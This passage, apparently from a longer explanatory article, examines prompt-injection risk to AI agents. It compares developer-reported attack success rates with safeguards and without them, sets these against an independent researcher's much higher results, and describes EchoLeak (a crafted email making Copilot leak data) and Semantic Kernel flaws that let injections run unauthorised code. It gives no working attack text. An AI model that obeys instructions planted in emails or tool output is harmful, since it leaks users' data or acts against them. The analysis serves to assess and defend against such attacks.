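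An older browser test did use an adaptive attacker, with 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of the attacks Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded against the model alone, and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards.

Whether the figures with or without safeguards apply depends on the product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs the probes, so the rates without safeguards don't apply to it. Those rates may be the right ones for a company that builds its own email assistant on the model and doesn't add comparable protection. The zero from the browser test doesn't apply to that assistant, because it was measured with safeguards the assistant lacks.

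### Findings from outside the developers' tests

People who attack finished products sometimes succeed far more often than tests suggest. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of 60 to 80%, on a small sample, against a product for which a test had found a 0.00% attack success rate. His sample is too small to establish a precise rate, but even a few successes would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were near zero.

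The two results can both be correct because a benchmark measures how often a particular collection of attacks works, while an independent researcher looks for one attack that works and then repeats it. As with the filter that misses one combination in a million, the average is a poor guide to what happens once someone has found an attack that works.

Some failures also lie outside the model. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw identified in 2025 that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. An injection could make the framework run unauthorised code because of how it connected the model's output to tools. A test of the model alone would have missed the Semantic Kernel flaws.

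Live contests against the newest model would narrow the gap between commissioned tests and outside findings. In earlier system cards, Anthropic published results from a contest in which participants attacked its then-latest model directly for rewards. The equivalent contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the model was released, so the July card relied on attacks that people and programs had developed against other models.

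### A small rate across millions of emails

If a company's assistants read ten million emails a day, and one in 100,000 contains an attack as strong as those in the IPI benchmark, they face 100 attacks a day. About one attack would succeed every ten days at the 0.1% success rate that Gray Swan measured for one attempt on Fable 5.1, and about three would succeed every day at the 3.1% it measured for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The difference between the models matters, but neither rate is safe if one successful attack can empty a bank account.

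This calculation treats the attacks as separate events, but as Anthropic notes, one email that works can compromise every agent that summarises it. A service might go for months without an incident and then lose thousands of accounts in one morning. The number of accounts lost depends on the best attack anyone has found and on how quickly the company notices and blocks it. The average success rate over a collection of attacks does not predict this number.

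Attacks could still be profitable at a success rate of 0.1%, although people who favour training hope otherwise. If a stolen account is worth $100, each email sent is worth ten cents on average to the attacker, and sending an email costs far less than that. The cost of sending emails would deter attackers only if the rate were much lower, though they must also pay to find an attack that works, and they lose money if the company blocks the campaign early.

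Developers have been fairly open about how often attacks succeed. When Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for attacks on its browser agent in 2025, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the figure as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that determined attackers with enough time would probably succeed more often than its tests suggested. Ten months later, the newer version of Shade did succeed more often.
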